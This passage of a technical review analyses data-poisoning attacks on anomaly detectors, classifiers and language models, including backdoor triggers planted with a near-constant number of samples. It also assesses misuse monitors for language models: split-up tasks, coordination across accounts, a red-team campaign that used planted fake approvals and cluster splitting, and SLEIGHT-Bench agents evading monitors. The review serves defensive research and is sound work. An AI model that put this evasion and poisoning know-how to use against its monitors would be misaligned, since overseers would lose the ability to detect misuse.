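Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out the trade-off between memory and security for a simple detector. The detector uses the average of n past records as a centre, flags any new record more than a distance r from it, and updates the centre with each record it accepts. The attacker wants the detector to accept one abusive record that lies outside this radius, and sends other records to move the centre towards that record.

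Unlike the simple mean in the earlier examples, this detector rejects wild records before learning from them. A record it accepts is at most r from the centre and counts for 1/n of the average, so it moves the centre by at most r/n. If D is the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii, then after i hostile records

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n) if the detector keeps all its data

D = i/n if it keeps a fixed number of records, under the best possible attack

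The first limit grows slowly because each new record counts for less as the data accumulate. Nelson and Joseph had proved a similar result in 2006. Under the second limit, new records don't lose influence, so the attacker's progress never slows.

Both formulas assume that the attacker sends all the traffic during the attack. Kloft and Laskov also considered an attacker who supplies only a share ν of it. Each hostile record then pushes the centre out by 1/n of a radius, while each honest record pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement never exceeds

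D = ν / (1 − ν)

The table gives the cost of various displacements under the three sets of assumptions.

| Displacement, in radii | Hostile records needed, all data kept | Hostile records needed, fixed window of n | Minimum share of traffic, fixed window with honest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11n | 0.1n | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.65n | 0.5n | 33% |
| 1 | 1.7n | n | 50% |
| 3 | 19n | 3n | 75% |
| 5 | 147n | 5n | 83% |

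The last column is good news for providers because it shows a limit to what an attacker can gain by continuing the attack. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can expect to move the centre by at most 0.053 radii. The centre moves 90% of that distance by the time about 2.4n records have arrived, so another year of poisoning would add almost nothing. Kloft and Laskov simulated an attacker with 5% of the traffic and a window of 100,000 records, and the centre followed the predicted curve over 500,000 updates.

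However, with the 1,024 independent features of the earlier example, the radius has to be about 34 standard deviations to include nearly all honest records. An attacker with 1% of the traffic could therefore move the centre by 0.34 standard deviations, and one with 10% could move it by 3.8. A distant cluster caused similar errors in the ordinary mean, so rejecting records beyond the radius barely helps with so many features.

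The proof also assumes that the centre of honest traffic stays fixed, but the detector needs updating only because that centre moves. If customers' habits happen to drift towards the abusive record, their drift adds to the shift the attacker causes.

A further problem is that the detector starts rejecting honest records as the centre moves away from them, and then fewer honest records pull it back. Kloft and Laskov's solution is to stop updating and return to a safe earlier baseline whenever the false positive rate exceeds a limit α. The maximum expected displacement is then

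[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With 5% hostile traffic and α at 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 when the detector accepts every honest record. To use the rule, a provider has to hold back new data, for example for 24 hours, until it can estimate the false positive rate. It also needs records it knows are honest. Kloft and Laskov had a separate set of 500 harmless requests for this, but a provider would have to find its own.

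### Tests on web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested their analysis on 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at a German research institute and 69 attacks of 20 kinds. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, and its initial false positive rate was 0.1%.

In the first test, the attacker controlled all new traffic and the detector kept 250 records. Whenever a new record arrived, the detector deleted the old one most similar to it. The detector's centre still moved steadily, even though this rule preserves variety better than deleting the oldest record. In simulations, the centre moved faster as the number of features grew. The attacker had to replace at most 35% of the original number of records, or about 88 requests, to get an attack accepted.

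The calculated share of traffic that an attacker would need if honest requests kept arriving ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, depending on the kind of attack. In a simulation of the whole process, one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2% failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

These shares are low because the attacks started less than a fifth of a radius outside the boundary. Abuse that looked more unusual would need more traffic. Kloft and Laskov thought that supplying 5% or more of a busy website's traffic could cost an attacker too much, but organised copying campaigns weaken that argument. At the example service, with 10 million honest requests a day, shares of 5.5% and 15.2% would be about 580,000 and 1.8 million hostile requests a day. The operation that Anthropic said peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day would exceed both, although a large provider probably handles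 far more than 10 million requests a day.

Kloft and Laskov assumed that the attacker knows the detector's current state, since anyone who can watch a website's traffic can build a similar baseline. An API customer sees only their own traffic, so a real attack on an API monitor would probably be less efficient.

### ANTIDOTE and a week of added traffic

The year before, in *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) had poisoned a more sophisticated detector. It monitored Abilene, a research network connecting 12 sites in the United States, for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The data were traffic volumes on 54 links, measured every five minutes for about six months in 2004.

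The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which the data vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, for example between day and night, so a few directions describe most of the normal variation. The detector learned these directions from a week of data. For each new five-minute interval, it subtracted the part of the traffic that lay along them and raised an alarm if too much was left over.

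PCA measures variation by variance, which a few extreme values can inflate. An attacker could poison the training data by adding irregular traffic between two sites during the training week, so that large swings on that route look normal. The detector would then subtract most of a later flood as ordinary variation, which would mask the attack.

Rubinstein and colleagues trained the detector on one week of traffic from August 2004 and tested it on the next week's, with a simulated flood in every interval on each of the network's 144 routes. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When the added traffic raised the average volume on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28% if the attacker could see only the traffic on one link and 38% if the attacker knew the traffic on the whole network. With a 30% increase, it missed about 90% of the floods from the attacker who knew the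 whole network's traffic, though such a large increase might attract attention.

These percentages measure extra volume. An attacker can spread a 10% increase in volume over a much larger share of the five-minute records, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the 10% contamination in the earlier tables.

One possible fix is to let the detector use more directions. In an earlier abstract, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, reported that this did not protect it. The 2009 study instead replaced the parts of the detector that extreme values could distort, and called the result ANTIDOTE:

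- It centred the data on a form of the median.
- It chose the directions with the largest median absolute deviation (MAD), where ordinary PCA would choose those with the largest variance.
- It set the alarm threshold from the median and MAD of the leftover traffic, using a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve.

ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the original detector at any given level of poisoning. It was only slightly worse on clean data, and it was better on average once the attacker added 5% to the traffic. At 20% added traffic, the original detector was close to random guessing, while ANTIDOTE's performance stayed fairly stable. ANTIDOTE also did better on two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, where the original detector could miss large floods even without poisoning because traffic on those routes lay close to the directions it treated as normal.

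The comparison probably understates both detectors' false alarm rates. Nobody knew which intervals in the real data contained genuine attacks, so the researchers counted an interval as harmless only if it was close to a smooth trend. This excluded legitimate but erratic traffic, which is the kind most likely to cause false alarms.

ANTIDOTE's advantage may also not last. The best-informed attack affected the original detector most and ANTIDOTE least, because the researchers had designed it against ordinary PCA. An attacker who knew about ANTIDOTE would design a different one. The simplest attack, which added a constant amount of traffic in about half of the intervals, chosen at random, worked as well as any other against ANTIDOTE. When the intervals with and without added traffic are similar in number, even a robust method has trouble telling which are normal, as the breakdown point of one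 half suggests.

### Poisoning over several weeks

Rubinstein and colleagues also simulated detectors that retrain every week, throwing out any intervals that the current detector flags. In their Boiling Frog attack, the attacker starts with a little extra traffic and increases it each week.

Average traffic had to rise by about 18% at once for half the floods to get past the original detector within a single training week. When the detector was retrained weekly, growth of 5% a week let half the floods through in three weeks. Growth of 15% a week raised the share of missed floods above 70% in the same time, and even 2% a week raised it above half within ten weeks.

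Removing flagged intervals from the training data gave little protection, because the hostile traffic that one detector missed was used to train the next. Under the slower attacks, the detector removed only about 5% of the hostile traffic. Under the fastest attack, it removed much more at first, but after about a month of poisoning it removed no more than under the slower ones.

ANTIDOTE held up better. With growth of 1% or 2% a week, it still missed fewer than 20% of the floods after ten weeks. Faster growth raised the share of missed floods for a few weeks, but the share fell again once the hostile traffic became extreme enough for ANTIDOTE to reject more of it. Robust estimates work best against attackers who increase the poison this quickly.

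These experiments had to use artificial traffic because the real network changed so much over six months that the original detector often performed poorly from one week to the next, even without poisoning. The artificial traffic had no long-term trend, so a slow attack was easier to distinguish from normal behaviour than it would be on a growing service.

### Poison that survives outlier removal

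Later research on poisoning moved from anomaly detectors to classifiers. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which followed Kloft and Laskov's work, notes that earlier poisoning research had covered only simple anomaly detectors. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. A natural defence against such poisoning is to run an anomaly detector over the training data first and delete the outliers.

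Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested whether deleting anomalous training examples protects linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature, such as each word in an email. The attacker added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean ones. The defender then deleted the most anomalous examples in each class and trained on the rest. The classifier's error rose from 3% to 24% when recognising spam in a collection of Enron emails, and from 12% to 29% when classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

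The five ways of finding outliers failed for different reasons. One deleted examples that were far from their nearest neighbours, which misses poisoned examples that are close together, however far the group is from everything else. Other defences measured the distance from the centre of each class. A 3% share of poisoned examples can't move those centres much, but the attacker could find examples that passed the distance test and still shifted the boundary between the classes.

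These results also cast doubt on other defences. Deleting examples that the trained classifier gets badly wrong may not work, because the classifier may have learned to fit the poison. Regularisation, another common precaution, limits the influence of single examples by discouraging the classifier from giving any feature a large weight. Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation could make the classifier easier to attack, because the classifier became less able to fit the small group of poisoned examples alongside the clean ones.

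None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the same defences, so a provider that had tested only against those attacks would have thought itself safe. The earlier experiments on ANTIDOTE have the same limitation, since nobody had optimised the attacks against it.

The attacker in these experiments had unusual advantages, though. It knew the clean training data, the training procedure and even the test examples. It could also choose whether each poisoned email was labeled as spam or legitimate. An API customer chooses the text of a request, but the provider decides whether to label it as abuse. The study also assumed that there were too many examples to check by hand, although poisoned ones might look strange to a person. The exact error rates are therefore a poor forecast for a provider's classifier. The lesson about coordination applies more widely, because outlier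 detectors work best on errors that arise independently, while an attacker coordinates its records.

### When the number of poisoned examples matters more than the share

All these studies measure the attacker's effort as a share of the data or traffic, which may be the wrong measure for large language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on datasets of 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They inserted documents that taught the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

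The number of poisoned documents needed was nearly the same for every dataset size. The largest dataset had about 43 times as many tokens as the smallest, so the poisoned share needed was roughly 43 times smaller. Smaller experiments varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data and the order in which the model saw the poison. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. The fine-tuning result is the most relevant to monitoring because a provider can build a misuse classifier by fine-tuning a language model.

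This seems to contradict Kloft and Laskov, whose limit depends only on the attacker's share of the traffic, but honest data probably affects the two attacks differently. Every honest record pulls a detector's centre back towards its original position, so offsetting twice as much honest traffic takes twice as much hostile traffic. A rare trigger doesn't occur in honest data, so honest records don't counteract it.

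The difference is clear in a toy filter that treats a phrase as suspicious if most past requests containing it were abusive. If a phrase appeared in 2,000 past requests, all of them abusive, an attacker needs to add more than 2,000 harmless-looking requests containing it before the filter treats it as harmless. With ten times as much data, the attacker needs more than 20,000, which is the same share. But if nobody else uses a phrase, a few dozen examples can be enough, whether the filter's data includes 100,000 other requests or 100 million. A neural network is far more complicated, and a trigger also has to outweigh everything else in the text, so the toy filter is no guide to how many examples a real backdoor needs.

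The right measure of poisoning for a learned misuse classifier therefore depends on the attack. An attacker who wants to make the classifier worse at recognising abuse in general has to outweigh the honest examples, so the share of poisoned examples matters. The number of poisoned examples is more informative when the attacker wants to create an exception that only they can use. Anomaly detectors based on a centre and a spread are exposed mainly to the first kind of attack, while a flexible classifier is exposed to both. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) compares attacks by the percentage of data poisoned. If an attack's success depends on the count, a percentage measured on a small dataset greatly overstates the percentage the same attack would need on a large one. Studies should report both the count and the percentage.

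*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) concludes from a result by Souly and colleagues that poisoning may become easier as models grow, because the effort an attack requires stays fixed while the training data expand. This is plausible for models trained on the public web, where anyone can publish a document and a larger dataset gives attackers more places to put one. It is less clear that this applies to a monitor, because the provider decides which requests to train on.

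Suppose a provider draws 100,000 training examples at random from a day's 10 million requests, and an attack needs 100 poisoned examples among them. Only 1% of requests are selected, so the attacker has to send about 10,000. If traffic grows tenfold and the sample stays the same size, the attacker has to send about 100,000. With a fixed sample size, the attacker therefore needs a fixed share of the traffic, here 0.1%. If the provider trained on every request, 100 poisoned requests would be enough regardless of traffic.

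### Classifiers retrained on flagged traffic

Providers have good reason to retrain classifiers on the traffic they flag, because mistakes such as flagging Dungeons & Dragons statistics are easiest to correct by adding those conversations to the training data with the right label. But there appears to be no public test from 2025 or 2026 in which someone poisoned a safety classifier while its provider retrained it on flagged traffic, so the risk has to be estimated from the experiments above and from older work on spam.

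Flagged traffic is easier to contaminate than total traffic because there is much less of it. If the example service flags 1% of its 10 million legitimate daily requests, it flags 100,000 a day. An attacker who sends 10,000 requests that day, all of which get flagged, supplies 0.1% of the traffic but 9% of the flagged requests. To teach the classifier that such requests are harmless, the attacker also needs reviewers to clear them. Every flag draws attention to the account that sent the request, so the attack may require many accounts.

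If a provider retrains its detector on unflagged traffic and labels all of it harmless, attacks that evaded detection become training data for the next version. The Boiling Frog experiments illustrate this risk, since the original detector let about 95% of the gradually added poison into its own training data.

Spam filters are the closest older comparison, because they learn from labelled messages and keep retraining. Some of the researchers who developed ANTIDOTE also attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words are typical of spam. By controlling less than 10% of the training messages, an attacker could get nearly 90% of the targeted spam classified as legitimate or uncertain.

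The group also tested a defence that checked each new message before the filter learned from it. The defence trained trial filters with and without the message, and rejected the message if including it made the filter noticeably worse on a set of known emails. This removed all the poison from a broad attack that made up 1% of the training data. Attacks aimed at blocking one particular future email mostly survived, because learning from those messages did little harm to the filter's performance on other mail. Even without an attack, the defence rejected about 3% of the training messages, and the share of legitimate email that the filter recognised fell from 97% to 95%. The defence could also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam because they looked different from earlier ones, which would leave the filter out of date.

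Some checks, including Kloft and Laskov's limit on false positives, measure how a new version of a classifier performs on examples the provider already trusts. These checks can detect poisoning that makes the classifier worse in general, but they are unlikely to find a backdoor because none of the trusted examples contains the trigger.

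## Experiments on detectors of model copying and split-up misuse

Detectors of model copying and split-up misuse must compare requests with one another. Researchers first built such detectors for small image classifiers and later adapted the idea to language models.

### Two early designs for image classifiers

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) designed *PRADA* to detect model extraction, in which a customer sends many inputs to a classifier and trains a copy on its answers. In the attacks known at the time, the customer was assumed to have only a few natural images, such as photographs of traffic signs, and sent those first, followed by synthetic images derived from them.

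PRADA checks each customer's queries separately. It tests whether the distances between them follow a bell curve, on the assumption that an honest customer's distances do. According to *D-ADD* (2025), a later paper on model copying, the test uses the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, a standard measure of how closely a sample follows a bell curve. Mixing natural and synthetic images produces distances that fit the curve badly. Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA detected every earlier extraction attack with no false positives.

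Juuti and colleagues also tested dummy queries, which don't help train the copy but keep the distances between queries close to a bell curve. Evading PRADA this way took three to ten times more queries. For a traffic-sign classifier, hiding 6,680 useful queries took 41,160 dummies, so only 14% of the traffic was useful. They called this estimate a lower bound. At an assumed tenth of a cent per query, the dummies would raise the attacker's bill from about $7 to $48, which is probably too little to deter an attacker. The same sevenfold increase would matter much more to a campaign that sends millions of long prompts a day.

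An attacker with plenty of natural images may not need dummy queries. *D-ADD* simulated a later attack that sends natural images from an unrelated collection, and concluded that PRADA is unsuitable for detecting it. Copying a language model is closer to this case, because the copier's prompts can be ordinary text.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, looked for queries that were too similar. They wanted to stop attackers who try to fool an image classifier by sending many slightly different versions of one image and watching how the answers change. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes the procedure:

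1. A neural network converts each query into a short list of numbers, so that images that look alike have similar numbers.
2. The detector stores these lists in a temporary buffer.
3. For each new query, it calculates the average distance to the k nearest queries in the buffer.
4. If that average is below a threshold, it flags the query.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained a network for the first step because attackers could easily evade a detector that compared pixels. A slight rotation changes many of an image's pixels but hardly changes how it looks.

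These comparisons required a lot of computation. *Blacklight* (2020) notes that the designers had tested the method only on small datasets, and that the detector reset itself after each detection to save computation. It therefore caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, and a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) explains that later detectors, including Blacklight, use faster, approximate measures of similarity. Adaptive attackers could still evade this family of detectors. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) note that an adaptive attack defeated even a later version with adjustable thresholds.

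Near-duplicates are also much more common in legitimate language-model traffic. A business that sorts its customers' emails might send the same instructions thousands of times a day, each time with a different email attached. A detector that flagged every close match would flag this business constantly.

### Finding a harmful project in one user's history

Brown and colleagues built their 2025 benchmark to test detectors for language models. They considered an attacker who has a weak model with no safety training and wants help from a stronger model that refuses dangerous requests. The attacker splits a dangerous question into harmless-looking ones, sends them to the strong model, and has the weak model combine the answers.

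Testing a defence against this attack requires questions that a strong model could answer but refuses to, and that weak models get wrong. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from WMDP, an existing test of hazardous knowledge, to make them more dangerous. They started with 4,800 of the rewritten questions. Several strong models without strict safeguards agreed on the answers to 4,042, and safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of those. After removing the questions that weak models could answer, they kept 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity.

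Splitting the questions worked well against the most cautious models. GPT-5 refused nearly all of the biology questions when asked directly, so it answered only 1.3% correctly. By splitting them up, the attacker got 50.6% right. Some of those answers would have been guesses, since the questions were multiple choice.

The study tested whether detectors could distinguish pieces of the refused questions from pieces of the original WMDP questions, which models answer freely. This is hard because the legitimate questions also concern hazardous subjects. Results are given as AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random abusive record above a random legitimate one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3, a published safety classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on split-up questions. After further training on a fifth of the benchmark's own prompts, it scored 0.89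 on jailbreak prompts and 0.76 on split-up questions.

Brown and colleagues then tried to judge each user as a whole. Their simplest detector gave a classifier the user's most recent queries, always fewer than 100. It worked when about half of those queries were harmful, but an attacker could push the harmful ones out of this window by sending harmless ones. If each query independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, a window of 50 queries has a 61% chance of containing no harmful ones.

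A better design kept a buffer of up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from the user's whole history of up to 400 queries, so harmless prompts couldn't displace more suspicious ones. A language model then read the buffer and judged the user. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the smaller Llama Guard model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

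Dilution still raised the false positive rate considerably, in line with the earlier calculation that detection takes more requests as the abusive share falls. Honest users who send many prompts probably make this worse. If an honest user's suspicion scores follow a bell curve, the 30 highest of 400 average about 1.9 standard deviations above that user's mean. A user with only 30 prompts has all of them in the buffer, so their average is the mean. The judge therefore has to adjust for how many prompts each user sends, or it will rate heavy users as more suspicious just because they send more.

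The defence also assumes that the provider can trace every query to one user. Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker could rotate among accounts, but point out that the rotation itself may look anomalous.

### Judging a conversation as it grows

Another approach is the sequential monitor that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed in 2025, described in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026). After each request in a single conversation, a language model reads all the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that they add up to something harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the monitor stops the conversation.

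Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested this on DecomposedHarm, a dataset of split-up tasks. Its section for AI agents, which are language models that act by using software tools, has 582 harmful sequences and 583 benign ones. Each harmful sequence has three to thirteen requests, and a label marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable. The monitor succeeded if it flagged the sequence at or before that request.

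The study compared ten language models as monitors. A small model with worked examples, or with instructions to reason step by step, did better than dedicated reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. Harmless requests inserted at random made the harmful goal harder to recognise.

Pramod and colleagues confirmed that monitors do better with context. For all nine models they tested both ways, a monitor that read the whole conversation had an AUC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than one that read only the latest message. The harmful requests came from DecomposedHarm, so this is not a fully independent check.

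The results supported the advice about small models less well. With Gemma 4, an open model from Google, step-by-step reasoning used 49 to 80 times as much output and raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.04. With Qwen3.6, it lowered the AUC slightly. Prompts with worked examples caused Gemma to give 10% to 31% of benign conversations the highest possible score, so no threshold could separate those conversations from the harmful ones.

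### Pooling evidence across accounts

An attacker who uses a new account for each piece of a task defeats both of these designs, because neither compares different users. The group behind the 2025 benchmark later built a monitor that compares different users, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026).

In the test attack, a coordinating model took on a hacking exercise and gave small, ordinary-looking jobs to stronger agents in separate accounts. The coordinator solved none of ten hard exercises on its own, but solved 37% with the agents' help. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor, which judges one conversation at a time, caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation but only 20% of those split across accounts.

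The new monitor handles each request in these steps:

1. A language model scores the request and its conversation for suspicion, from 0 to 1.
2. Another model converts the conversation into an embedding.
3. The monitor compares this embedding with the centre of every existing cluster of conversations. If the nearest is similar enough, the conversation joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
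4. The cluster keeps its suspicious conversations in a buffer, without exact duplicates and with the most suspicious first.
5. If either the request or its cluster looks suspicious enough, a second language model reads the request together with the most suspicious conversations from the buffer. It then allows or refuses the request.

A single request reaches the second model if its score is high but not high enough for refusal. A cluster reaches it if the sum of its k highest scores exceeds a threshold and k earlier conversations score above a minimum. For example, if k is 5 and the threshold is 2.5, five conversations that each score 0.55 add up to 2.75, so the cluster goes to review even though none of them would have qualified alone. Since no score can exceed 1, a single extreme score can't exceed this threshold by itself.

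The second model's instructions are to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or security exercises.

Clustering requests as they arrive reduces the computation needed. If each embedding has 1,024 numbers and the service has 27,200 earlier conversations in 500 clusters, comparing a new request with the 500 cluster centres takes about half a million multiplications. Comparing it with every earlier conversation would take 28 million, and regrouping all the conversations from scratch by comparing every pair would take hundreds of billions. Brown and colleagues report that about 99% of requests took hardly longer than with a standard monitor. The delay mainly affects the few requests that go to the second model.

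### Results at 10 and 100 times background traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues randomly mixed the attack conversations into a stream of benign ones from coding agents and web assistants. The stream had 10 or 100 times as many benign conversations as harmful ones, for example 27,200 benign and 272 harmful. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test with five samples of background traffic. The standard monitor used the same language model and safety instructions.

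A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false positive rate was the share of benign conversations in which the monitor refused at least one request.

| Background traffic | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
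| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The benefit is clearest in the last two rows. To catch 85% of campaigns, the standard monitor would interrupt about 2,450 of the 27,200 benign conversations, and the stateful monitor about 1,170.

The recall figures are uncertain because they come from only 50 tasks. A recall of 65.8% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and new background samples don't add new attacks. The 11-point lead at 100 times background is therefore only moderately strong evidence, though testing both monitors on the same attacks makes the comparison more precise than two separate tests would.

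Brown and colleagues measured time to detection as the number of harmful steps an attacker completes before the first flag. At 100 times background, one setting of the stateful monitor had 85.0% recall and a 99th-percentile time of 25.4 steps, compared with 68.3% and 37.2 steps for the standard monitor. The measure counts missed campaigns at their full length, so when a monitor misses 15% of them, the 99th percentile probably falls on a missed campaign. The improvement of about 30% may therefore mean that the stateful monitor caught more of the longest campaigns, and it doesn't show that a typical campaign ended 12 steps earlier.

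Counting a campaign as caught after one refusal is also generous. If each of a campaign's ten conversations has an independent 13% chance of a refusal, 75% of such campaigns will have at least one. The attacker may still finish the other nine pieces, then reword the refused one and try again. To stop the campaign, the provider would have to act on the whole cluster, which could also contain honest customers.

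Brown and colleagues say that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as background traffic grows. One likely reason is that a cluster with more benign conversations has more that score highly by chance, which is also why busy users look suspicious. The provider must therefore raise the threshold for pooled evidence.

Real abuse may be far rarer than one conversation in 101. In the earlier example, one in 10,000 of the service's million accounts was abusive. If each account held one conversation a day, a false positive rate of 1.47% would interrupt about 14,700 honest conversations daily. That might be tolerable if the penalty is one refused request, which the customer can rephrase or send elsewhere. It is far too high for suspending accounts, which would require a rate of about 0.009% by the earlier calculation.

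### The red-team exercise

Brown and colleagues also had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. This red team made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. Its members could see the suspicion scores and each request's cluster, and they could clear the monitor's memory. A real attacker would have to infer most of this from refusals and bans.

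The team used four types of attack: splitting a task within one conversation, splitting it across accounts, disguising harmful work as ordinary code review or debugging, and planting text meant to influence the second model, such as fake approvals. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions with planted text (82%) and all 29 that split a task within one conversation. Catching all 29 is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%.

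The monitor also caught disguised requests unrelated to distributed tasks. The attackers tended to reuse similar wording when they switched accounts, so related attempts ended up in the same cluster. The monitor became more likely to flag a harmful request as related activity accumulated in other sessions, but more activity within the same conversation stopped improving detection after the first few thousand tokens.

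The exercise exposed two failures in the monitor's memory. In one, attackers renamed files or used different vocabulary for the same work, and the embedding model placed their conversations in several nearby clusters, which delayed review. In the earlier example, ten conversations that score 0.55 each are more than enough to send a single cluster to review. If they are split into clusters of four, three and three, the highest total is 2.2, below the threshold of 2.5.

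This is a form of masking. When a reworded conversation starts a new cluster, it attracts similar later conversations that would otherwise have added to the evidence in the first cluster. The hostile records therefore split the evidence between clusters, rather than inflating the standard deviation as the decoys did in the earlier masking example.

The other failure was that ambiguous records stayed in memory too long and caused many false positives. Five old conversations that score 0.55 each keep their cluster's total at 2.75. Every later request that joins the cluster then goes to the second model, which may refuse an honest request because of the other records in the cluster. This corresponds to swamping when an attacker supplies the old records. Honest customers can also cause it by accident, for example if a company's security staff ask several borderline questions.

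In response, Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to assign each request to a set of related clusters, so that it again combines scattered evidence. It also now removes exact duplicates and passes only the most suspicious records to the second model. But drawing on more clusters also brings in more honest conversations, which could worsen swamping. The monitor still keeps reworded copies, and ranking records by suspicion doesn't in itself remove an old one with a high score. Deleting old records would help honest customers, but it would also help an attacker who waits between steps.

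None of the four attack types was meant to shift the cluster centres with large volumes of traffic. Each centre moves when a conversation joins its cluster, much like the updating average that Kloft and Laskov studied, so such poisoning should be tested separately. The exercise also shaped the final design, and a new team might find weaknesses that the first one missed.

### How far the results carry over

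The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues has about 6,200 simulated conversations between users and AI agents, on which the study compares 17 monitor configurations. It tests the kind of language-model judgement that the stateful monitor depends on, but it can't test the clustering across accounts because it covers only single conversations.

Its main addition is a time window for each harmful conversation, which starts when the agent first commits to a harmful act and ends when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends off the stolen data at message 68. A flag on message 1 of that conversation would be too early to be justified, and a flag on message 71 would be too late to help.

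The table gives results for four monitors, all using Gemma 4, on split-up tasks. Recall is the highest each monitor reached with a false positive rate of at most 10%. The last two columns give the share of harmful conversations in which the first flag fell inside the window. The researchers chose the best threshold for the first of these columns after seeing the results, but set the threshold for the second beforehand using separate benign conversations.

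| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | In window, best threshold | In window, threshold fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| Intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Agent's latest action, in context | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Suspicious passages picked out by another model | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 38% |

The monitor with the highest recall had the worst timing because it usually raised its first flag too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags from three monitors and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing message. A provider might well want to know about this, so the timing figures understate how useful the flags are. But a score that rewards speed, like the ones in the two studies of split-up tasks, can't distinguish a well-timed flag from a lucky guess on the first message.

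The thresholds were unreliable too. Those set to give a 10% false positive rate on 58 benign conversations gave rates from 1.3% to 13% on new ones, depending on the monitor and its language model. For a 2% rate, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type on Gemma had no usable threshold, because too many benign conversations had the highest possible score and a stricter threshold would have flagged nothing. A provider that copied the settings of the 2026 stateful monitor might therefore get quite different false positive rates on its own traffic.

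Monitors designed for split-up tasks didn't necessarily work on other misuse. The benchmark also includes prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains hidden instructions meant to take over the agent. The monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation fell from an AUC of 0.96 to 0.52, close to guessing, because the hostile instructions were present even when the agent ignored them. The monitor that judged the agent's latest action reached 0.985.

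Inserting harmless requests had little effect in this benchmark, lowering recall by 1 to 5 percentage points on Gemma. The same tactic had badly weakened the detectors in the 2025 benchmark. The number of harmless requests added probably explains much of the difference. Pramod and colleagues inserted one into each gap between harmful requests with a probability of one half, so a typical sequence of seven harmful requests gained about three harmless ones. The 2025 benchmark included users whose harmful requests were a much smaller share of the total.

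Pramod and colleagues also made versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these on most models, and the monitor that judged overall intent flagged 82–99%. The researchers count these flags as false positives because no harm followed. A provider looking for abusive accounts might disagree, since the user did try to get the harmful work done. The provider would have to decide which errors it cares about before pooling such flags across accounts.

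The study included a small adaptive test in which a language model reworded stored conversations, without changing what the agent did, to get them past two of the monitors. It succeeded in at most 5 of 40 cases. Pramod and colleagues contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, in which the agent is the attacker and can choose its actions to fit a cover story. At a 1% false positive rate, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of the 40 SLEIGHT-Bench attacks in all ten trials. A person who misuses an agent can change the requests and try again, so they have more freedom than the model that reworded fixed conversations.

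### What simulated traffic cannot show

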